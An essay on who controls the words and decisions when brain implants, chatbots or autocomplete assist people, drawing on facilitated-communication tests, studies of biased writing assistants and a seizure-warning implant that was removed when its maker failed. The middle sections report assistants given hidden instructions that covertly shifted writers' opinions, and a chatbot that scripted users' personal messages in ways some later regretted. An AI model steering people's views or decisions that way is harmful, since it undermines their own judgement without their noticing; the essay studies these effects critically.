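A 30-word reply has roughly 150 letters, or about 150 bits of information at one bit per letter, the estimate Zheng and Meister used for typing. Someone who picks one of a chatbot's four equally likely drafts supplies two of those bits, and the chatbot and the message it is answering account for nearly all the rest. Those two bits could still matter a great deal if one draft accepts an invitation and another declines it. But if all four accept, the person can only decline by rejecting them all and typing a reply.

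Smith's statement seems right about responsibility. A politician, for example, is responsible for a speech that someone else wrote. Tangermann raises the separate worry that authorship may be lost. People who write to Smith may want to get to know him, and they can't tell from a drafted reply whether the humour is his. His openness about using AI helps, because they at least know it might not be.

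Smith can also read every draft before posting it and reject any he dislikes. But a draft he finds acceptable could still differ from what he would have written, and writing assistants can shift people's opinions even when those people approve every word.

### When helpers wrote the words

People have been confidently wrong before about who was writing the words in assisted communication. In facilitated communication, a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person points to letters on a keyboard. The method became popular in the United States in the early 1990s and was used mostly with autistic people who spoke little or not at all. Many seemed to produce full sentences and show unexpected abilities.

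Staff at the O.D. Heck Center in New York State used the method with 25 autistic people, and the center tested it in an experiment that Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz published in 1993. According to a critical account, *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, the researchers chose 12 clients who could apparently type at least single words with help, and nine helpers who firmly believed in the method. The helpers told the clients that the experiment was meant to show others that the method was real.

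A screen divided the table so that the client and the helper could each see a picture that the other couldn't. The client then had to type the name of their own picture, an everyday object. The researchers used several conditions:

- Only the client saw a picture, and the helper supported the client's hand.
- Only the client saw a picture, and the helper did not touch the client.
- Both saw the same picture, with physical support.
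- Each saw a different picture, with physical support.

*Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014) reports that pairs of clients and helpers typed a picture's correct name only when both had seen it. When the two saw different pictures, some answers named the helper's. Across 180 trials, judges found no clear case of a client naming a picture that the helper had not seen, so the clients' control score was zero.

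The helpers did not know they were choosing the letters, and the result devastated them. The students in Wegner and Fuller's study made the same kind of error when they credited their own answers to a partner.

Supporters of the method objected that testing made clients anxious and that some had trouble finding the right word on demand. Anxiety could explain wrong answers or silence, but it is hard to see how it could make a client type the name of a picture that only the helper had seen.

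Saloviita and colleagues tried to meet these objections in Finland. They tested all 11 children who used the method regularly in two schools. The tests included a speech therapist the children knew and used no screen. Helpers closed their eyes or couldn't see the material, and the researchers accepted approximate descriptions. The method still failed for every child. Two of the children could write a few words by themselves, and they did worse with help. They looked at the keyboard when they typed alone, but not steadily when a helper held their hand.

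A few researchers still argue that the client plays a limited part in writing the messages. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, measured one client's movements during typing and argue that the client was at least partly the author. They concede that most controlled tests have failed to show client authorship. Their case may be an exception, but it is no reason to trust messages from other clients who haven't passed a hidden-goal test.

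### An equivalent test for implants

Harrell's implant has passed a hidden-goal test, which is the most important way it differs from facilitated communication. In the copying task, he could see the sentence but the decoder had no access to it. The decoder still got 99.2% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000, which would be impossible by guessing. Harrell can also read the output and reject it by using his gaze to press on-screen buttons. The clients at O.D. Heck had no comparable way to object, because their complaints would also have passed through the helper.

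The language model resembles a helper in one respect. It predicts what the person will say, and it can produce fluent sentences from a weak signal. Copying tests mostly use ordinary sentences, to which the model already assigns a high probability, and some have also used sentences from the training data. In one study of an implant that spoke at 47.5 words a minute, each sentence in the main test had appeared in the training data about seven times on average, according to the review *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

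A stricter test would use pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "I want to see my doctor" and "I want to sue my doctor". The experimenter would randomly pick one sentence from each pair for the user to say, without telling the software, and calculate the control score for the word that differs. If the score were much lower for pairs in which one sentence was unusual, the language model would be overriding the user.

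The test could also copy the trials in which the client and helper saw different pictures. Language models often use context such as earlier messages, so the experimenter could give the model a conversation about dinner and ask the user to say something about a funeral. Sentences about food would then reveal the model's influence, just as answers naming the helper's picture revealed the helper's. The experimenter could also ask someone in Smith's position to express an unexpected opinion, then check whether the reply he approved still expressed it.

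Another check is to remove the person's signal. Jayalath and Parker Jones gave their system recordings that belonged to different words, and its error rate rose from 36.6% to 88.3%, so the original result depended on the right brain activity. An influential earlier method failed a similar check. It identified 22.3% of words from real recordings and 22.0% from artificial signals that contained no brain activity. Overlap between the recordings for neighbouring words revealed how long each word lasted, and the software had learned to guess words from their length. As with facilitated communication, the researchers did not intend to deceive anyone.

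These tests matter most for people who cannot correct the output. One participant in Kunz's study could move only his eyes. If someone lost eye movement too, and an implant produced a fluent request to stop treatment, their family would have no independent way to check it. The family would need evidence that the system had recently followed that person's choices between unlikely sentences.

### Speed and choosing one's own words

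Before the implant, Harrell communicated at 6.8 words a minute through people who had learned to interpret his speech, or 6.3 by typing with a head-controlled mouse. With the implant he is roughly eight times faster, and he has made it his main way of communicating, using it to talk with his family and to keep a full-time job. Someone communicating at six words a minute usually can't finish a sentence before the conversation moves on, so speed also affects whether people can say what they want.

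Harrell switched to silent speech, accepting some loss of accuracy to go faster. When he voiced his words as he tried to speak, the system got more than 99% of them right at 30.6 words a minute. When he moved his face silently, it got 96.5% right at 49.7 words a minute. Silent speech therefore gave him about 48 correct words and almost two errors a minute, compared with 30 and fewer than one. He also found it less tiring.

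Harrell chose differently from the people in Kim's study who were more satisfied when they steered a robotic arm themselves. But although he gave up accuracy, he still decided what to say and could correct mistakes that mattered. He changed about one word in eight in the sentences he corrected, and left many "mostly correct" sentences as they were, presumably because his listeners would understand them.

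Corrections also affect future sentences. In Works in Progress' *Brain-computer interfaces* (2025), Sergey Stavisky, a neuroscientist who helps lead the research, explains that the team updates the decoder with sentences Harrell marks as completely correct. The researchers told Harrell to be strict, even about a missing plural. If he approved sentences that were merely close, the decoder would gradually learn to treat the language model's wording as his.

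Drafted replies save users more effort but give them less control over the wording. Few people would mind if a chatbot worded their meal order or their thanks to a stranger, but the exact words of a message to a daughter, or of consent to an operation, may be worth several minutes of typing. Users can best judge when the wording matters, so a speech system should let them turn drafting off, and lower the weight of the language model, as easily as Harrell can correct a word.

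| System | Goal | Start | Execution | Stopping | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implant at home (Card and colleagues) | Harrell | Harrell, by trying to speak | Decoder and language models | Harrell, by correcting or rejecting the text | Rated 92% of sentences at least mostly correct, including corrected ones; agency not rated |
| Inner speech (Kunz and colleagues) | Researchers, using cued sentences | Participant; one also tested a keyword | Decoder and language model | Not tested in mid-sentence | Less effort than attempted speech |
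| Brain2Qwerty v2 (InfoQ) | Researchers, using memorised sentences | Volunteer, by typing | Decoder and language model | Not tested | InfoQ describes accuracy only |
| Drafted replies (Tangermann) | Smith, perhaps with ideas from Grok | Smith | Grok | Smith, by not posting | Responsible for the content |
| Facilitated typing (Wheeler and colleagues) | Researchers, using a picture | Helper, unknowingly | Helper, unknowingly | Not tested | Helpers believed that the clients were typing |

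## Instructing and writing with AI without an implant

A chatbot can draft replies for someone with a keyboard as easily as for Bradford Smith, who types with a brain implant. People without implants can share work with a machine in two ways. They can give an order and let the machine carry it out, or they can do the work themselves while the machine suggests how to continue, as autocomplete does in email. People who give orders can be in charge of the result but have little feeling of having produced it. Suggestions can change what people want to say, even when they feel entirely in charge.

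### Giving an order

Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, tested whether people feel agency over results they have ordered from a computer. In their main experiment, 47 people played an online game in which a ghost-shaped character moved left or right to win or lose ten points. Each round had three steps:

1. The person pressed a key.
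2. After 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right".
3. After another 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, the character moved in that direction.

In some rounds, people pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In others, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. People's control score for the direction was therefore 1 with the arrow keys and 0 with the space bar.

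To measure intentional binding, the researchers asked people after each round to estimate the length of one of the two intervals. People judged the gap between the keypress and the voice about 42 milliseconds shorter than its real length would predict, and the gap between the voice and the movement about 31 milliseconds longer, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Didion and colleagues conclude that people had an immediate feeling of agency over the computer's response but not over the final result. The researchers had found much the same in an earlier experiment with 35 people and a plain moving square. They also describe a 2014 study by Pfister and colleagues in which one person pressed a key to signal another to act, and neither person showed binding for the final result.

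People's explicit judgements were different. Every 18 rounds, they rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the character's movement. They mostly gave high ratings when they had chosen the direction and low ratings when the computer had chosen it at random, even if that choice had won them points.

These ratings seem more trustworthy than the binding results. The second interval began with the computer's voice, not the person's own action, and nobody estimated the full interval from keypress to movement. Binding was also about the same whether or not people had chosen the direction, so it did not reflect the difference in control that the ratings showed. The firmer finding is that people can tell, when asked, whether the choice was theirs, though they may well lack an immediate feeling of agency over what they order.

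Didion and colleagues recommend making people pause and reflect if designers want them to take responsibility for their instructions. They also caution that pressing a key to move a ghost is far simpler than instructing a personal AI agent or a military system.

### Leaving more of a flight to the computer

People seem to feel less agency when a computer fills in more of the details of their instructions. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) asked 13 people at a French aerospace laboratory to supervise a simulated aircraft. None had particular expertise in controlling aircraft. Whenever another aircraft appeared on the flight path, theirs had to turn.

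With the least automation, participants chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to carry it out. At the second level, the computer chose the heading. At the third it also entered the heading, and at the highest it also carried out the turn while the participant watched. After nine conflicts at each level, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

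The ratings fell with each increase in automation. Participants also judged the delay between the command and its result to be longer as automation increased, except when the real delay was only 0.75 seconds. Berberian and colleagues take these judgments as support for intentional binding because they closely followed the ratings. But participants didn't press a key at the highest level of automation, so they timed the interval from a light and a sound instead. This change may explain some of the difference between that level and the others.

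The two middle levels are the most informative. The computer chose the heading at both, so the aircraft made the same turn unless participants disobeyed. But participants felt less agency when they no longer had to enter the heading themselves. Their sense of agency apparently depended on how much of the work they did as well as on how much they decided. If that holds for other kinds of work, people who hand whole tasks to AI agents may feel that the results have little to do with them, even when they get exactly what they asked for.

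### An assistant with an opinion

When a machine helps someone write, the person does more of the work but may lose some control over the aim. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. Hidden instructions made the suggestions support the view that social media is good for society in one group's assistant, and the view that it is bad in the other's.

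People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for its side in their sentences. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Since the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the difference suggests that the assistant changed the answers of roughly one person in ten.

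This experiment reversed the hidden-goal test. The researchers varied which side the machine was set to favour and checked whether the person followed.

Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggested words and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant, so they were not just accepting text to finish quickly. The assistant's opinion still affected the posts of people who took four to six minutes, though only about half as much as the posts of people who took less than 160 seconds.

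Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, followed this up with two experiments. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. For another group, reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect, so the suggestions did more than supply information.

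The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had asked for participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how much each person's views changed. Only the people with an assistant changed their views, and they moved towards its position. Neither experiment tested whether the change lasted.

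According to Dolan, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who accepted none of the suggested words. Williams-Ceci's own description, that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", is less definite. It could mean only that the average still shifted when the researchers included those people.

### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

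Few participants thought the assistant had affected them. In the 2023 experiment, 34% of people whose views it supported, and about 20% of those whose views it opposed, agreed that it had inspired or changed their argument. Only 10% of the first group and 30% of the second disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". In the later experiments, about three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. This wording may exaggerate how many people missed the bias, because someone can find a suggestion reasonable and still see that it takes one side.

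Williams-Ceci's team also told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Warnings can work in other settings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, gave people AI recommendations for medical decisions and told them how often the AI was wrong. People followed fewer incorrect recommendations and picked up less of the AI's bias when this was presented as a risk of error rather than as a level of accuracy. The results may differ because a medical recommendation can be plainly wrong, so a warned person knows what to look for, whereas a one-sided case against the death penalty may contain no errors.

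### Why writers felt in control

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) came closest to studying both the AI's influence on writers and what the writers felt. Nineteen people wrote about social media with a biased AI assistant. Immediately afterward, the researchers replayed each session with the writer, pausing to ask what they had been thinking.

People usually began with their own ideas, such as friends they had made online, then stopped to read a suggestion when it appeared. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. Deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion took less effort than thinking of something to say, and they often kept it if it did not contradict their views. Some then adapted it to their own experience. The assistant could therefore determine which points they considered, even though they judged each one for themselves.

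Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Others felt the assistant interfering with their thinking but still felt in charge of the text. One typed fast so the assistant had no pause in which to interrupt, and another noticed that the suggestions were suspiciously positive.

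The researchers also analysed records of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When the assistant suggested a topic, people were more likely to write about it, even in their own words. This is weaker evidence of influence than the opinion shifts, because the assistant continued whatever people had already typed. Someone who had begun to write about loneliness would see more suggestions about loneliness.

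### Signing a text that does not feel like one's own

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 people, in which GPT-3 wrote the whole of a personal text, such as a postcard. People generally did not feel ownership of the text (the sense that it was their own work) or consider themselves its authors, but they often published it without crediting the AI.

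The more influence people had on the text, the more they felt it was theirs. Adapting the AI to their writing style made no difference to whether they credited the AI. Their sense of ownership was therefore a reasonable guide to their contribution, probably because they could easily see that the machine had done the writing. With autocomplete, people wrote most of the sentences themselves, and the assistant's contribution was harder to see because it affected what they chose to say.

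The studies also show that claiming authorship is poor evidence of feeling like the author. People gave similar reasons for not crediting the AI and for not crediting a human ghostwriter. They may have been following custom, since few people expect a postcard to list its contributors.

### Controlling the result but not the aim

Giving a computer orders and writing with an AI assistant can separate people's feeling of agency from their actual control, in opposite directions. The people who moved the ghost with arrow keys decided where it went, although their immediate feeling of agency may have ended with the computer's reply. In the social media study, people could delete any word they disliked, but the assistant had already affected what they wanted to say. An ordinary hidden-goal test would miss this influence, because most people could probably argue whichever side an experimenter assigned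 them, with either assistant.

None of these experiments fully measured both how much agency people felt and how much they had. The studies of orders recorded feelings of agency, but the researchers fixed how much control people had and never gave them a private goal to test it. The 2023 opinion experiment measured influence but not felt agency, for which asking whether an assistant changed someone's argument is only a rough substitute. The later experiments seem to have used the same question. Bhat and colleagues asked 19 people about control and could see their texts change direction, but could not know what any of them would have written unaided. Draxler and colleagues compared feelings with claims of authorship, not with changes in what people wanted to say.

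An experiment could close this gap by recording people's opinions, giving them a biased assistant, asking how much control they felt, and then measuring their opinions again. If the opinions of those who felt most in control shifted as much as everyone else's, feeling in control would not have protected them.

### Handing judgement to a chatbot

People also ask chatbots directly what to think or do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. Claude itself classified the conversations to protect users' privacy.

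The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with Claude's, or lead them to act in ways that do not reflect their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they can rarely tell from a transcript what someone values or does next. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, and BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* puts the rate for actions at one in 6,000. With moderate cases included, the overall rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in those about software development.

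In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were dating. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Some people who sent the messages came back with regrets like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret.

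Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and for those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but partly because the researchers used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases.

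These ratings measure satisfaction rather than a sense of agency, and a transcript can't show what the person would have done without Claude. The rates are also uncertain. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a summary of the research on the forum LessWrong, suspected that the rate of false alarms could exceed the reported rates. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, and the classifier would flag that many if it wrongly marked one in 1,300 harmless conversations as severe. In the researchers' checks, more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, which is not precise enough to rule this out. The true rate of harm could also be higher, since many people who regret following advice never tell the chatbot.

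Outsiders cannot easily settle this question. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often address questions the companies chose themselves. It describes a pilot in which three external institutions designed studies using Claude data.

Developers use people's preferences to train their models, so if people approve of a chatbot that makes their decisions, training could make it do so more often. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which predict the answers people will prefer, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. The model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

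| Case | Goal | Start | Execution | Stopping | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered movement (Didion and colleagues) | Researchers set the aim of winning points; the person or computer chose the direction | Person | Computer | Not tested | High ratings when the person chose, low when the computer did |
| Automated flight (Berberian and colleagues) | Researchers; the person or computer chose the heading | Person, except at full automation | Person and computer, in varying shares | Person, by withholding the command, except at full automation | Less agency at each level of automation |
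| Biased autocomplete (Bhat and colleagues) | Person, influenced by the assistant | Person | Person, with some suggested text | Person, by rejecting or editing | In full control |
| Advice and scripts from Claude (Sharma and colleagues) | User, sometimes following Claude's judgement | User, by asking | Claude drafts and the user acts | User, by ignoring the advice | Agency not measured; approval often above average |

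### Advice a person would endorse

People can change their minds without losing control. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice usually gets more of what they want, and someone who learns a relevant fact may come closer to saying what they really think. Sharma and colleagues accept this, and don't define people as disempowered just because they defer to someone or lose a skill. For example, a person who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where they like if they have GPS.

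One way to separate good influence from bad is to ask whether the person would endorse it on reflection, knowing how it came about. Several of the writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed seemed to accept the assistant's influence. One saw in the replay that they had moved away from their neutral position and said, "but I was fine with it". The researchers had set the assistant to take a side but revealed this only after the interview, so these answers don't show whether the writers would have endorsed its influence had they known.

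Telling people everything would not fully solve the problem, because they would reflect on it with opinions that the influence may already have changed. Someone who wrote with the favourable assistant might sincerely endorse their new view of social media, but might have endorsed the opposite view after writing with the critical one. In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, people kept their new opinions even after the researchers told them about the bias. They may have thought again and still found the arguments convincing, or the information may not have been enough to undo the effect.

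A stricter test would be whether the person would have reached the same view with an assistant that argued for the other side. This is probably too strict, because people's opinions always depend partly on which newspaper they read or which friend they talked to. But there is a reason to be more suspicious of autocomplete than of a newspaper. Similar arguments changed people's minds more when they appeared while people were writing than when they appeared in the list, so the quality of the arguments cannot explain the whole effect. The company that runs an assistant could also push millions of people in the same direction at once. Naaman told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the result of an election.

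The endorsement test works better if people record what they think before the machine makes its first suggestion. Naaman, for example, turns to AI only after he has written down his own thoughts. If he then changes his mind, he can see that he has and ask whether the reasons were good.

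## A seizure-warning implant and the company that controlled it

Fifteen people with epilepsy in Australia received an implant that predicted their seizures and warned them, and they decided what to do. One of them, Rita Leggett, came to feel that the device was part of her, and it gave her more control over her life. But after NeuroVista, the Seattle company that made it, ran out of money in 2013, she had no say in whether she could keep it and had to have it removed.

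### How the warnings worked

The journalist Christine Kenneally tells Leggett's story in The New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* (2021). As an adult Leggett had a seizure every week or so, and medication did not control them. After one fall, surgeons had to rebuild her jaw with a piece of her rib. In November 2010 she became the fourteenth person in the trial. The system worked as follows:

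1. Sixteen electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity.
2. Wires under the skin carried the signals to a unit in her chest, which sent them to a handheld unit that she was supposed to keep with her.
3. Computers in a laboratory looked for patterns that came before her seizures. They needed recordings of about half a dozen.
4. From then on, the handheld unit showed a red light and beeped when the system predicted a seizure.

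Leggett's first warning came while she was at the hairdresser. The researchers had told her to expect about 15 minutes' notice, enough time to walk home and get into bed. Later she took medication whenever the light came on, and it had time to work before a seizure could begin. Kenneally reports that she had no seizures as a result.

The warnings gave Leggett more actual control, because whether she had a seizure, and where she was if she had one, now depended partly on what she chose to do. But she could not easily check any single warning. If she took a pill after the light came on and no seizure followed, either the pill had prevented one or none had been coming.

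The device did not stimulate her brain, and she could always tell its red light from her own thoughts. In that respect, the coupling was much looser than a speech implant's. She still told Kenneally, "We became one." People can evidently feel merged with a machine even when they can easily tell its contribution from their own.

### Six patients' accounts

For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 patients, five in person for about an hour each and one by email. Four said the device had given them more confidence or control. One of them felt able to "push on" and do things like play cricket. A fifth patient ignored the warnings and carried on as before.

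The remaining woman, Patient 3, felt that she had lost control. She had never thought of herself as an epileptic, and the device was "always beeping and always red". Previously, she had felt strange only during a seizure. Now she felt sick and different from other people all the time, and she became depressed.

Kenneally describes a very similar case. Hannah Galvin joined the trial at 22 and felt almost at once as if someone else were inside her head. Her warning light flashed constantly because the implant was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. The accurate warnings gave her little extra control because she could hardly have taken a pill or gone home each time.

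Patient 6 was at the other extreme. She said that the device "became me" and that she felt she could do anything, and her words match those Kenneally attributes to Leggett. Gilbert and colleagues describe her as dependent on the device's predictions. They also see her confidence as a possible form of self-estrangement, in which people become strangers to their former selves, and suggest that she may have had a distorted idea of what she could do. They acknowledge that interviews alone can't settle this.

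Interviews with six people can show that such reactions occur, but not how common they are. Gilbert reached Leggett two years after she lost her device, and the loss may have affected how she remembered it. Feeling in control was probably also an imperfect guide to how well the device worked. Kenneally reports that it was remarkably effective for three of the ten patients who completed the trial, so at least one of the four people who felt more in control was not one of those three.

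Gilbert and colleagues suggest that researchers might decline to implant such devices in people who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image. That would have spared Patient 3, but it is a broad restriction to base on one person. Galvin complained about her device and felt that nobody at NeuroVista took her seriously, so an easy way to have it switched off or removed might have helped her more than that restriction.

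### Losing the device

NeuroVista had spent $70 million and could not find more investors. Leggett's doctors let her keep the implant for as long as they could, and her husband asked whether anything could prevent its removal. Kenneally calls the removal inevitable, because nobody from the company would have been there to help if the battery ran out, a wire broke or the site became infected. If Leggett had a choice, it was between surgery she did not want and a device that nobody would maintain.

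*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) followed one patient from the trial over six years. She reported lasting trauma after the removal and a break in her sense of being able to act. The paper describes her as "robbed" of abilities the device had given her, and identifies potential evidence that this infringed her rights.

When Kenneally interviewed her later, Leggett still wept over the device, but she had learned to notice a "flip-floppy" feeling that could come before a seizure. She took medication when she felt it, sometimes after asking her husband, and no longer had seizures. So she had kept, or regained, some of the control she had feared losing. This doesn't cancel the harm she described, and she said she would love to have another implant.

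The removal violated her rights only if it harmed something that a right protects and somebody had a duty to prevent that harm. In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) examine the case both on the view that a mind can extend into a device and on the view that it can't. On the first view, which Clark and Chalmers defended with the example of Otto's notebook, removing the implant took away part of the patient's mind. But the removal harmed her on either view, just as someone who loses a wheelchair loses much of their ability to get around whether or not the wheelchair was part of them.

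The duty is harder to establish. Zhao and Lin (2026) argue in *Consent in flux* that a patient who agrees before surgery to have an implant eventually removed should not be bound by that agreement years later, because nobody can know in advance what living with it will be like. If a competent patient changes her mind, her present wish should carry more weight than the form she signed. They want researchers to ask for consent again at intervals, and to let people leave a study without giving up the implant.

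Their argument is persuasive about whether a surgeon may remove a device. It does less to keep the device working, because a patient's refusal of surgery does not pay for engineers to maintain it. Someone would have to set that money aside before the company failed.

### Control over the device itself

The device gave Leggett much more control over her actions than she had over the device itself. She could ignore a warning, turn off the beep, or leave the handheld unit behind, as she did when she walked down the aisle at her wedding. The researchers and the company controlled the algorithm and the technical support. Galvin also lacked control over the device, although she wanted the opposite outcome from Leggett.

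| Patient | Goal | Start | Execution | Stopping | Settings | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leggett | Leggett | Implant gave the warning; Leggett decided whether to act | Leggett, by taking medication or going somewhere safe | Leggett, by ignoring the warning | Researchers and NeuroVista | "We became one" |
| Galvin | Galvin | Implant gave the warning; Galvin decided whether to act | Galvin | Galvin could ignore a warning, but the light kept flashing | Researchers and NeuroVista | As if someone else were in her head |

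Even a simple setting, such as the threshold for a warning, can matter a great deal. Suppose a system warns its user whenever the estimated chance of a seizure passes that threshold, and the user has one seizure a week. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Over ten weeks | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures with a warning | 9 | 6 |
| Seizures without a warning | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 50 | 10 |

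Someone who lives alone might prefer the low threshold, and someone whose medication makes them drowsy might prefer the high one. A company afraid of lawsuits over missed seizures might choose the low one for everybody. If it lowered the threshold in a software update without telling anyone, users would see more red lights and could reasonably conclude that their epilepsy was getting worse. They would still decide how to respond to each warning, but the company would have altered the evidence they were using.

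NeuroVista harmed Leggett without being hostile to her, by going out of business. Musk proposes making an AI part of a person so that it cannot be a rival. Doing so would not remove the danger of this kind of harm, particularly if the AI ran on a company's cloud servers.

### Who controls present implants

Developers still control much of how implants work. Casey Harrell can correct his speech implant's sentences and mark the ones that are right, but the research team updates the decoder. Support after a trial is also uncertain. In November 2026, people who have taken part in implant trials published recommendations in the BCI Pioneers Coalition's *OUR BCI* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), they ask researchers to maintain devices for a reasonable period after a trial, give participants plenty of time to prepare for removal surgery, and set aside money to support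 them through it.

For seven and a half years, Ian Burkhart, who co-founded the coalition, had an implant in his motor cortex that let him move his paralysed arm. Surgeons removed the implant in 2021 because of an infection where a cable entered his scalp, and he lost the movement again.

Medical causes like this are the usual reason for removal. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications, of which 83% reported removals because of medical complications and 44% reported removals or repairs because of faulty hardware. Only seven were about BCIs, so the proportions may differ for them. Still, guaranteed funding and technical support would not let everyone keep an implant, since they would have addressed Leggett's problem but not Burkhart's.

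### Implants that write to the brain

NeuroVista's device gave Leggett information, which she could weigh as she would a doctor's advice. An implant that stimulates the brain can also change the mood or wishes that influence a person's decisions.

*Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes a woman with depression who received deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes inside the brain deliver small currents. Her implant also read her brain activity and stimulated only when that activity passed a threshold linked to her symptoms. Whoever set the threshold therefore helped decide how severe her symptoms could get before the device responded. An update could change her mood without any sign, such as a red light, that the device was responsible.

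Goering, Klein and colleagues warn in *Staying in the Loop* (2017) that self-adjusting stimulators may take the person "out of the loop" of control. That risk is real, but a severely depressed person may already have little control over their mood. If the stimulation lets them get up and do what they had wanted to do for months, it could increase their control overall.

It is hard to decide whose judgement to trust about the settings. Vooijs and colleagues describe a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose stimulator did nothing for the disorder but made her noticeably happier, and who asked to keep the stimulation. Her happiness was a reason to continue, but the device had helped produce her wish to keep it on.

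Kenneally describes the reverse case, in which a woman in a trial of stimulation for depression felt detached from herself after surgery and became suicidal. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she thought she had not yet had time to benefit from it. They told her she was not competent to decide. Gilbert, who found her emails coherent and rational, thought that removing it in such a situation would arguably violate her human rights. Letting doctors dismiss a patient's wishes because of her implant gives them control over her, but requiring them to accept every wish could mean acting on wishes that the implant caused.

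One company's chief executive says that a single implant has both stimulated a patient's brain to aid recovery from a stroke and let the patient control a computer, Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*. Ienca and Andorno warn in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (2017) that an outside attacker could override a user's signals and take over a device such as a wheelchair. An attacker who could alter stimulation remotely might not need to override anything, because patients in Desmurget's experiments experienced the wishes that an electrode produced as their own.

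### What binds anyone

Most rules written specifically for neurotechnology are advice. UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices from design to disposal, and Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that it is not legally binding. The recommendation draws attention to products that can influence behaviour or foster dependency, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. Governments may turn it into law, but a patient can't enforce the recommendation itself against a company.

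In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General recommended that states ban the coercive use of neurotechnology in their justice systems, including stimulation and devices said to read intentions. Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) points out that this recommendation does not bind governments either. The European Commission's ethics advisers came closer to Leggett's problem in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (2026), which calls on regulators to look beyond brain data to the models, cloud services and business practices behind these devices.

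China approved an implanted brain-computer interface for clinical use in March 2026 and has issued three sets of ethics guidelines since 2024. Zhao and Lin found nothing in the guidelines about patients who come to depend on an implant and want to keep it. Hubei province has set a price of 3,139 yuan for removing an implant, but there is no equivalent arrangement for keeping one. Zhao and Lin think this could make removal the default.

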